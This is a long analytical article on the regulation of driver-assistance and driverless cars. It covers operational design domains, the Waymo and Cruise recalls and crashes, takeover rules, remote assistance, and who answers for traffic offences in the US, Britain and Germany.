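US regulators have done more to keep drivers attentive than to limit the roads where driver-assistance systems can be used. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. The update added warnings and stricter attention checks but did not confine the system to motorways. Nearly three years later, a Democratic member of the House was still asking NHTSA to act on the misuse of Autopilot and FSD (*House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, Claims Journal, 2026).

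Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal want to turn the NTSB's advice into law. U.S. Congress' *Stay in Your Lane Act* (2025), which they introduced on December 17, 2025, covers any system that can steer and control speed together, so it includes Level 2. A manufacturer would have to do three things:

- define the conditions in which its system is designed to function safely;
- send that definition to NHTSA and publish the identical text on its website;
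- make sure that the system does not operate outside those conditions.

S. 3536, a US Senate bill, would impose civil penalties on a manufacturer whose system operated outside the conditions it was designed for. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 3536 (119th) Congressional Activities*.

The bill lets the manufacturer define the conditions its system is designed for and gives NHTSA no explicit power to reject that definition in advance. Tesla could declare that FSD is designed for every public road in the country, but it would then be claiming that the system works "safely" on all of them. The bill defines "safely" as presenting "no more than an inconsequential risk". If Tesla published that claim on its website, lawyers would probably quote it after crashes.

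A rival House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would also write the operational design domain into federal law, but it covers only Level 3 to 5 systems, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. It would require manufacturers to self-certify, with a structured argument and evidence, that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. A House subcommittee passed the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026, Reason reports. It would not settle the dispute between Tesla and the NTSB, which is about Level 2 systems.

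### Robotaxis among the cones

Waymo's robotaxis did not take paying riders on motorways until November 2025, when the company opened motorway trips to some of them after more than a year of tests with employees and their guests, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). In its announcement, Waymo (2025) cited millions of miles of motorway driving and promised a "safe and reliable service".

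In Phoenix, one Waymo car on April 11, 2026 and five more on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, lists these incidents, and they account for the "at least 13" entries reported in The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. One rider wrote that he had "felt utterly helpless" as his car went through the cones with his girlfriend beside him, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

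Waymo withdrew from motorways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (SFist, 2026) and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began to resume motorway operations on June 25, after updating the software. Riders returned to motorways in Phoenix on July 29, and San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Miami were to follow, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*.

The recall notice gives two causes. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, which is a fault in monitoring. Some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway, which is a fault in planning. A badly chosen weight in the cyclist formula could produce the same kind of planning fault. A car with that fault might recognise the cones and still drive between them.

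The notice does not mention the operational design domain, so it is unclear whether the Bay Area roadworks were inside Waymo's. In J3016's examples, the motorway feature described earlier excludes roadworks, while a robotaxi meets unannounced roadworks inside its domain and gets a new path from a remote assistant. The danger to road workers would be the same whether or not the roadworks were inside Waymo's domain. If they were inside, the cars drove badly in conditions the company had said they could handle, and if they were outside, the cars failed to stay out or to stop once they were in.

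The entries in Phoenix should have been easier to prevent, because the closures were planned. An operator that gets the schedule in time can delete a closed stretch from the road graph, as it did with the motorway in the invented trip. The remedy now includes better measures for keeping cars out of planned zones. Cars also slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which is sensible because by the time a car is certain, it may already be among the workers.

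Crash figures would not have revealed the problem. A company can have a good average over the whole domain and still be wrong about one part of it. When Waymo issued the recall, NHTSA's data listed only four incidents involving its cars on or near motorways around Phoenix, none of them in a construction zone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers, though it warned that the comparison is difficult.

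### What a declared domain vouches for

A precise domain ought to make accountability simpler. A company that declares the conditions its system is designed for vouches for the system in those conditions. After a crash, an investigator can compare the actual conditions with the declared ones. This is easier when the declared limit is measurable, such as "rain up to 10 mm an hour", than when it is vague, such as "good weather".

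Limiting a system to the conditions it was designed for works fairly well for robotaxis, because the company that sets the limits also has to enforce them. The company has to explain a crash inside this domain, where the system drove badly, as well as a crash outside it, where the system probably should have stopped. It also loses revenue if it makes the domain too narrow, because it can't sell trips outside it.

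If a supervised car has no lockout, drivers can switch the system on anywhere, and a narrow declaration can protect the manufacturer by shifting risk to the driver. Suppose the manual declares that the system is designed for dry motorways with clear markings. Customers will also use it on wet country roads, and the manufacturer can call every crash there misuse. Narrowing the declaration further would leave customers with more of the risk, and the manufacturer might not lose any sales. This is the best argument for the Stay in Your Lane Act. With a mandatory lockout, a narrow declaration would make the product less useful, so the manufacturer would have a reason to declare the conditions it believes the system can handle.

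A manufacturer could still avoid responsibility by declaring a vague domain. Nobody could check whether a road falls outside "roads suitable for supervised driving", and the software couldn't enforce that limit either. ISO says the boundary should be objective, but the bill doesn't require the manufacturer to follow ISO's format or use any numbers. A permissive definition raises the same difficulty over conditions nobody thought of. For example, the manufacturer can hardly claim to have tested the system in wildfire smoke, yet its definition includes smoke because it doesn't exclude it. It seems fair to hold the manufacturer to that definition, since it chose the permissive form.

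Even an exact boundary helps only if the system can detect when it has crossed that boundary. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns aircraft that land by camera, points out that the limits set for a whole system don't always match the limits of the data used to train its learned parts. For example, a car's domain might include all daylight, although its training recordings contain very little low sun on wet tarmac. In those conditions the car is within its declared domain but beyond what it has learned to handle, and a monitor that checks only for daylight won't detect the problem.

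A second neural network could detect unfamiliar scenes, but it would also fail in some conditions. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes such detectors from its method because a learned detector would need its own operational design domain.

J3016 doesn't count every brief change in conditions as an exit, and it leaves the system to determine when a change is serious enough to require fallback. In one example, a Level 3 car that needs visible lane lines continues through a short faded stretch and issues a takeover request only when a longer one follows. This is reasonable, since requests for every worn patch would be disruptive. But the car's log records the software's assessment of the road, which may be wrong. An investigator also needs evidence from outside the car, such as rainfall measurements and the road authority's closure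 notices, because a car that never recognised a construction zone will have logged an ordinary motorway.

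## Who decides when the system cannot continue?

Someone has to decide what happens next when rain exceeds a car's design limits or the software can't interpret a junction. A Level 3 car signals the person in the driving seat to take over. A Level 4 car has to stop itself if it can't continue, but it may also send a request for advice to the operator's remote staff. A supervised car needs none of these arrangements, because its driver should already be watching the road.

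### Ten seconds on the motorway

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets when a Level 3 lane-keeping system, used on motorways at speeds up to 130 km/h, must request that the driver take over. If the end of automated driving is foreseeable, for example at a motorway exit, the system must issue the request early enough to stop the car before that point if the driver doesn't respond. If something unexpected happens, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load fallen from a lorry, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

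| Time since the request began | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car shows a visual warning and adds a sound or vibration. Its screens stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving. The system keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The warning becomes more insistent and includes vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the person has not taken over, the system begins to stop the car, with its hazard lights on |
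| Standstill | The system switches off, and the car stays put until someone drives it |

The system may begin stopping the car immediately after a severe failure. Otherwise, the person has at least ten seconds to take over before the system does this, and she can still take over while the car is slowing down.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the target maximum the regulation normally sets for this kind of stop, it needs another 163 metres. But the regulation requires a forward sensor range of only 150 metres at that speed, which the car covers in about four seconds. The system therefore has to be able to stop for a blocked lane without the human's help, which takes about 130 metres at 5 metres per second squared. The human decides how to continue, for example by changing lanes, leaving the motorway or creeping through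 the roadworks.

### Taking over without having watched

The user of a Level 3 system has to take over driving decisions when she knows least about the road. She is allowed to look away while it drives, so she may have been reading for half an hour when the takeover request comes. She then has to find out where the other cars are, how fast her own is going and what has gone wrong. The requests also tend to come when driving has become harder, because roadworks and missing lane markings are typical reasons for them.

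The software has been tracking the surroundings, but the regulation doesn't require it to tell the driver much of what it has detected. It must show an instruction to take over, with a picture of hands on a steering wheel. An explanation is optional, though a short one, such as "left lane closed ahead", would take a second to read and tell her where to look.

The car must check that the user is available to take over. It has to treat her as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, have each indicated within the last 30 seconds that she could do so. Otherwise, the car warns her and issues a takeover request no more than 15 seconds later. This check should detect that a user is asleep, but it can't establish that a user who is awake knows about a lorry in the next lane.

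The check at the handover has the same weakness. She passes it by taking hold of the wheel and looking mainly at the road or the mirrors, which she can do in a second or two. The system then stops driving altogether, because the regulation forbids it to switch automatically to another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed.

Measured takeover times vary widely. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, describes a simulator experiment in which people took over at their own pace, with times ranging from roughly 2 to 26 seconds. Under the UN timing, the car could already have been stopping when the slowest person took control. Even after taking control, a driver may need more time to understand the traffic around her, which is a good reason for laws that give her immunity from prosecution for a short time after a takeover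 request.

### Stopping is also a manoeuvre

If nobody takes over, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Despite the name, this condition need not carry the lowest possible risk, as Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

A car can stop on the hard shoulder, in the slowest lane or in its current lane. Stopping in its current lane may leave it in the path of fast traffic, but moving to the shoulder to avoid that danger may require crossing a lane with other cars in it. The United Nations regulation requires the car to stop in the place that reduces risk the most under the circumstances, and allows systems to drive faster than 60 km/h only if they can change lanes during such a stop.

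The regulation also lets the stopping car make others brake slightly harder when it changes lanes. In an ordinary lane change, the system must not make an approaching car brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. During this kind of emergency stop, the figure rises to 3.7, and the system only has to aim to stay below it. Regulators have decided in advance how much inconvenience and risk the stopping car may impose on the driver behind.

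In a robotaxi, the developer makes most of these choices. It decides which stopping places are acceptable, how far the car may drive to reach one, and when the car should stay where it is. The decision about when to stay put was the important one in San Francisco on October 2, 2023.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running robotaxis in the city. That evening, a pedestrian crossing against the signal stopped in the lane next to an empty Cruise car. A human driver in that lane hit her and fled, and the impact threw her in front of the robotaxi. Koopman used reports that Cruise had commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

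| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet ahead. Braking at this moment would have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The software commanded braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and the software classified this as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
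| 1.83 | The car set off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected to the car, which was already pulling over |
| 8.8 | The car stopped for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains how the software chose between pulling the car out of traffic and keeping it still after a collision. The choice depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this crash, the software misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, so it pulled the car over. The car stopped because it detected a slipping wheel, without detecting the person underneath. Had it not detected the wheel slip, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

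Pulling over is often the right choice, and it probably seemed a sensible default to Cruise, whose cars had already caused friction with San Francisco over congestion and interference with emergency crews. But after a collision that could have involved a person, the developer should make staying put the default, because a car that moves unnecessarily may crush someone, while one that stays put unnecessarily blocks a lane for a few minutes.

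Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from remote staff before it moved again. The car waited only a twentieth of a second, so the staff had no chance to object. According to an engineering report that Cruise commissioned, an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 driving systems and changed it so that a car would stay still in the same situation. Cruise estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car, but a large fleet can cover 10 million miles in weeks.

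The federal penalties were for Cruise's reporting, not for the manoeuvre. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 and entered a deferred prosecution agreement over a false record it had given NHTSA, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. It also paid $1.5 million under an NHTSA consent order on crash reporting. IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined Another $500K for Filing False Crash Report* also reports a $112,500 fine from the California Public Utilities Commission.

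In meetings with officials, Cruise had played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging, but its staff had not pointed the dragging out. According to Cruise, the outside lawyers who reviewed these meetings found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive.

### Advice from a distance

A remote assistant only advises the car, whereas a remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates it from a distance in real time. If the connection is lost, the software in a remotely assisted car can go on driving or wait, but a remotely driven car no longer has a driver and has to stop by itself. Even a brief delay matters in remote driving, because a car at 50 km/h travels seven metres in the half second it might take for a picture to reach the remote driver and a command to come back.

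Advice can be specific. After a Waymo car hit the girl outside her school in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The assistant chose where the car should go, but this still counts as assistance if the software did the steering and braking.

A car can get advice from staff only if someone is free to answer. In December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm, and the outage led to more requests than staff could answer promptly.

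Requests for help can back up within minutes. Suppose 40 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 80 requests a minute. If cars send 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 120 a minute. After ten minutes, 1,200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach an assistant.

During that quarter of an hour, nobody is making decisions about the individual car. It stands still because its developer made waiting the default and the fleet operator hired 40 assistants rather than 100. Waiting is usually safe for one car at one junction, but hundreds of cars waiting at once can block a fire engine. A company therefore needs a plan for the fleet as well as a fallback for each car.

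### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop and wait. The NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus while children were boarding.

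An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An assistant in Novi answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them without Waymo's software, and nobody was hit.

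The assistant's wrong answer seems to have led the car to pass the bus, since the car had stopped and was waiting for that answer. But the assistant only answered a question about the bus and did not order the car to pass it. The software was driving the whole time, so under J3016 the system made the decision to go.

That answer is correct under the taxonomy, but it leaves out Waymo, which designed the exchange. Waymo determined what the car would ask, what the assistant could see, and that the car could set off after a single "No". The decision to pass the bus was therefore mainly Waymo's, with the assistant's mistake as one of its causes. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It would help to know what pictures the assistant had, how long they lasted and whether the stop arms were visible in them. An assistant who saw a clear video and answered carelessly would be much more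 at fault than one who had a blurred image and a few seconds.

Waymo could also have required more evidence for going than for staying, because an assistant who wrongly answers "Yes" delays the car by perhaps half a minute, while one who wrongly answers "No" may cause it to hit a child. Suppose that assistants get one such question in a hundred wrong. If two had to answer "No" independently before the car could move, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 times. The real improvement would be smaller, because a poor picture could mislead both, but the second answer would take only a few seconds. Waymo could also let the software's detection of a stop arm overrule a "No".

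### A recall and the incidents after it

Waymo's cars had earlier had trouble with school buses even without a wrong answer from a remote assistant. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the company had designed its cars to avoid delaying priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that were stopping for a school bus then calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and set off again to clear the road.

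Staying stopped for a school bus and not holding up a bus are both reasonable goals, but the software put them in the wrong order. In a rulebook like the one Censi and colleagues describe, staying stopped for the school bus would have needed to rank higher. The Cruise car made a similar mistake when it moved to clear the road when it should have stayed still.

The Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo corrected the software between November 5 and 17, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The company counted 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

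The district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating while the district's school buses were running, and Waymo refused (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The NTSB is also investigating incidents from January 14 and March 25, 2026. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) covers the March incident.

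In November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The January 12 case suggests one possible explanation. The fix stopped the software from giving too much weight to clearing the road, but an assistant could still give a wrong answer. Whether the other incidents had the same cause is unknown.

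In its defence, Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times every week, have had no collisions in these events and do better than human drivers. It says human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. In Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the company adds that it has received no citations since March 2026.

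Waymo may well be right that its cars do better than people, and the five other vehicles on January 12 are hardly evidence against it. But Austin's human drivers meet far more school buses than Waymo's cars do. A fair comparison needs the rate of violations per encounter for both groups, which the public statements don't include. The months without citations are encouraging, though they include the summer holidays. The absence of collisions is weaker evidence, because most illegal passes don't cause one, whoever is driving.

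### Releasing a manoeuvre

Under Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles, a car that cannot continue proposes a manoeuvre, and a person called the technical supervisor decides whether to approve it. The car still drives itself, so the supervisor is not a remote driver.

Under a German-style rule, the request in Austin would have been something like "Pass the stopped bus?" The assistant might still have misjudged a picture of flashing lights, but she would have known what her answer would lead to and might have looked again before approving the maneuver. The rule would have helped in the Cruise crash only if it had covered pulling over after a collision as well as continuing the trip.

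A supervisor who approves hundreds of sensible manoeuvres a day may stop checking each proposal carefully, and a long queue would also push her to hurry. The company could then blame her for a mistake that its staffing made likely. The German rule makes her decision clearer, but she still needs enough time and clear enough pictures to recognise a manoeuvre she should refuse.

These designs also give an investigator different evidence. For Level 3 lane keeping, the UN regulation requires the car to record each takeover request, the reason for it and how the person took over, with times accurate to within a second. It does not specify a record of conversations with remote staff. The table shows what a well-kept log could contain under each design.

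| Arrangement | What the log can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover request | When the system asked, and when the person took over | Whether she understood the traffic by then |
| Stop chosen by the system | How the software classified the situation, and which response it chose | Who at the developer linked that response to that situation, and why |
| Question to a remote assistant | The question, the answer and the time of each | What the assistant saw, and whether she knew what the car would do with her answer |
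| Release by a technical supervisor | Which manoeuvre the car proposed, and who approved it | Whether she had the time and information to refuse |
| Remote driving | The distant driver's steering and braking commands | What she could see when she gave them, unless the log includes the delayed video |

A company can fill some of these gaps by keeping the pictures it sent to its staff along with their answers. It also has to get the record to the people who need it. Koopman notes that in the Cruise crash, the contractors in the remote assistance centre seem to have known almost at once that the car had dragged someone, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning.

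## Who answers for a traffic offence when software is driving?

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo robotaxi made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over, but there was no driver to ticket. Their department explained online that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", and the officers reported the "glitch" to Waymo (Newsday, 2025).

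The planner made the tactical decision to do the U-turn, but California police could only ticket a person for a moving violation (an offence committed by driving, such as running a red light). These tickets were meant to correct someone's driving, so they counted against that person's licence, as a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026), but a Waymo car has no such licence.

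Parking fines go to a car's registered owner, so nobody has to work out who chose the parking space. If you lend your car to a friend who parks it illegally, you get the fine. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so an officer can leave a ticket on the windscreen as usual. San Francisco gave the company 589 parking tickets in 2024, with fines totalling $65,065, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026).

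### Florida and Texas

In a supervised car, the human driver answers for everything the software does, as police in Colorado told the Tesla driver they had stopped for speeding. A driverless car needs a different rule, and the rule varies between American states.

Florida's statute treats an engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, according to Legal Reader. This accurately describes what was driving, and it protects a passenger from a ticket for a turn she didn't choose. But software can't pay a fine or be deterred by one, so the police have nobody to punish unless another rule makes a company responsible.

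In Texas, the vehicle's owner or the holder of the relevant authorisation is responsible for a traffic offence committed while the system is driving, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz. The state can also restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation.

For a robotaxi, the owner and the authorisation holder may well be the same company. The difference will matter more if individuals start buying driverless cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told Popular Science that one company could develop the driving system, another could install it and a third could buy the vehicles. It is fair to fine a family for bald tyres on their driverless car, because they are responsible for maintaining it. Fining them for an illegal U-turn makes less sense, because they didn't choose the turn and can't change the software that made it.

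### What a California notice does

California made the manufacturer answerable for traffic offences. Assembly Bill 1777, signed in 2024, created the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which police have been able to issue since July 1, 2026. The law treats the maker of the driving technology as the manufacturer, so Waymo gets the notice even though Jaguar built the car. The DMV's spokesman said the manufacturer is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour.

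The notice lists the alleged offence, the time and place, and the car's number plate. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), after a traffic stop the officer can either tell the company's remote staff that a notice is coming and leave it in the car with the registration papers, or hand it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer reasonably believed that the driving put others at risk of injury and marked the notice for priority review.

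The DMV can ask for video of the stop and for data on the car's speed, steering and braking. Unlike an ordinary ticket, which doesn't show why a human driver made a mistake, these records could help the DMV find out whether a U-turn came from a missed sign, an error in the map or a badly chosen weight in the cost function.

But a notice carries no set penalty. Under the statute in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, it doesn't create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest it. The Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says it is unclear what, if anything, the DMV will do with a notice.

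The committee also points out that police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice. A manufacturer that fails to pass on a notice can lose its permit, but the DMV may never learn that the notice existed. After Cruise's false crash report, it seems unwise to rely on manufacturers to hand over evidence against themselves. If police sent copies directly to the DMV, the agency could easily check them against the notices it receives from manufacturers.

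### When an emergency official changes the route

California's rules also let public officials intervene during a trip. Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders can send a manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message", which identifies an area that its cars must leave or avoid. The message must include the restriction's initial duration, which officials can extend.

The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, gives the manufacturer two minutes to *direct* its fleet to leave or avoid the area, and sets no deadline for the last car to get out. At 40 km/h a car travels 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so it could drive through a small zone before the instruction arrived. People often misdescribe the rule as giving the cars two minutes to clear the area, as Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) does.

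Still, the message lets officials control decisions that the passenger and the fleet operator would otherwise make. Suppose a fire breaks out beside the robotaxi passenger's destination station, and the fire department closes the surrounding streets to driverless cars. The operator has to delete those streets from the road graph. Because the station is inside the closed zone, no route to it remains, and the passenger has to get out somewhere else. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars already in a zone must leave, no others may enter, and a company can lose some or all of its permit for a violation.

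A police officer has to be at a fire to wave an ordinary taxi away from it, but a message can reach every car in a fleet at once. This power needs limits because officials could use it to keep people away from a lawful protest. The statute limits it to emergencies, defined as sudden, unexpected events that demand immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services. A planned march wouldn't seem to qualify, although a march that turned violent might.

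Officials can also control an individual car. The manufacturer must answer their calls within 30 seconds, and its remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it or make it move as the official directs. The power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, shows why legislators wanted a deadline. According to the committee's paper, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

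A stationary robotaxi can do more harm than one that makes an illegal turn. On March 1, 2026, shortly after 2 a.m., a gunman opened fire in Austin, Texas, killing at least three people. A driverless Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene, forcing it to take another route. According to Centrum.cz, a police officer then took the controls and parked the car in a garage. Between 2:10 and 2:30, firefighters reported up to five more Waymo cars blocking emergency crews on nearby streets.

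An exclusion zone could have kept some of the later cars away. It would probably have helped the ambulance less, because officials need time to learn where an emergency is and send the message. For a car already in the way, it matters more that remote staff answer quickly and that a police officer knows how to drive it away.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers both cars whose users may have to take over and cars that never need a driver. Parliament passed it in May 2024, but the main scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

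To qualify, a car must pass a self-driving test, which requires it to be able to travel "autonomously". This means equipment controls the car and nobody is monitoring it or the road in order to intervene immediately. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) can't pass in its present form, because the driver has to watch the road. A driver who uses such a system in Britain therefore remains responsible for every offence.

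The car must also drive safely and legally. The Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for driving at least as safe as that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It resembles the standard British courts already use to decide whether a human has driven carelessly.

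Under the Act, a car travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. One illegal U-turn doesn't prove that a car has failed this test, but a car that makes the same turn at every junction with the same sign has probably failed it.

Every authorised car has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which has general responsibility for making sure the car keeps passing the test. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can order this company to fix the fault or make amends, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it should have provided, and senior managers can be guilty too.

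The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" while the system is driving. She is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. She keeps the duties that don't depend on steering or braking. For example, she must be fit to drive, so she can't be drunk even when the car is driving itself. She must also make sure that the car is insured and roadworthy and that children wear their seat belts.

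She must also respond to takeover requests. If she ignores one, her immunity ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out, even if she never touches the wheel. The car must still deal safely with her failure to respond. This division is sensible because she could not have prevented the software from speeding while she was reading, but she could have put the book down when the takeover request came.

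A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so the Act requires a licensed operator to oversee the trip. The operator must detect and respond to problems, while the authorised self-driving entity remains responsible for how the car drives. One company can do both jobs. If two companies share them, both could face action when a car blocks an ambulance, the self-driving entity for the software that stopped the car there and the operator for leaving it there.

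### Germany, and rules for approving cars

German law splits the duties among more people. A person who activates a Level 3 system legally remains the driver, even though she isn't steering. She may look away from the road as long as she stays ready to take over. German traffic fines generally require intent or negligence, so if she stayed ready, she should not be fined for the software's mistake. That would leave her in much the same position as a British user-in-charge, except that she may have to argue that she wasn't at fault, while the British user has an explicit immunity.

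For driverless cars, Germany's 2021 law divides duties among the keeper, the technical supervisor who approves manoeuvres, and the manufacturer. The keeper, who runs the car and is often its owner, has to maintain it and make sure someone carries out the supervisor's duties. The manufacturer has to assess the risks, train the people who operate the car, and show that its electronics are protected against attack. Each can be at fault for neglecting its own duties, so an investigator has to work out which duty was neglected before knowing whom to pursue.

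International vehicle rules determine which cars a country can approve, but leave each country to decide who gets the ticket when an approved car makes an illegal turn. The United Nations' vehicle forum had scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a regulation covering automated driving systems generally, not just Level 3 lane keeping. The draft required manufacturers to manage safety throughout a system's life, present a reasoned case that the system is safe, and report problems once cars are on the road.

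The table compares who answers when the software runs a red light, and what each arrangement leaves to the person in the car.

| Legal arrangement | Who answers for the red light | What the person in the car still answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised car | Driver | All of the driving |
| Florida, driverless | The system, as the legal operator | None of the driving |
| Texas, driverless | Owner or authorisation holder | None of the driving, unless she owns the car |
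| California, driverless | Manufacturer, through a notice to the DMV | None of the driving |
| Britain, with a user-in-charge | Authorised self-driving entity | Being fit to drive, insurance, seat belts, taking over when asked |
| Britain, without one | Authorised self-driving entity, with a licensed operator overseeing the trip | None of the driving |
| Germany, Level 3 | Driver, if she failed to stay alert or take over in time | Staying alert and taking over |
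| Germany, driverless | Keeper, technical supervisor or manufacturer, depending on whose duty failed | None of the driving |

### Fines as a running cost

A human driver who keeps breaking the law pays fines, collects points and can eventually lose her licence. California's notices carry no fines or points, but Walker Smith calls them "an indirect mechanism to enforcement" because they can lead the DMV to restrict a permit. Whether that works as well as a fine depends partly on how well fines work against a large company.

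San Francisco's parking tickets suggest that small fines do little to change how automated cars park. Gazetteer SF reports that Waymo received 4,178 tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by July 19, 2026. The fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket and roughly $1,700 a day. Waymo's Bay Area fleet grew from more than 800 cars to more than 1,200 in a year, so it paid about two dollars a day per car, or less. The fleet's growth could explain much of the increase in tickets, so the cars weren't necessarily parking worse, but there is no sign that the fines made them park better. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Waymo car drove around San Francisco with a parking ticket still on its windscreen.

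A developer could add the fine to the planner's cost function. Suppose stopping in a bus bay saves a passenger a two-minute walk, and one such stop in 200 leads to a $115 ticket. The expected fine is about 58 cents per stop. If passengers value the shorter walk at a dollar, the company makes money by breaking the law. Nothing suggests that Waymo has done this calculation, but a fine this small wouldn't deter a company that did.

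Larger fines for moving violations would have a similar problem. Waymo provides roughly half a million trips a week, so if a state fined it $300 for each of 100 offences a week, the fines would cost it six cents a trip. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, says in Speedway Media that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but a record of violations lets the DMV act on patterns.

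### Does the threat of losing a permit work?

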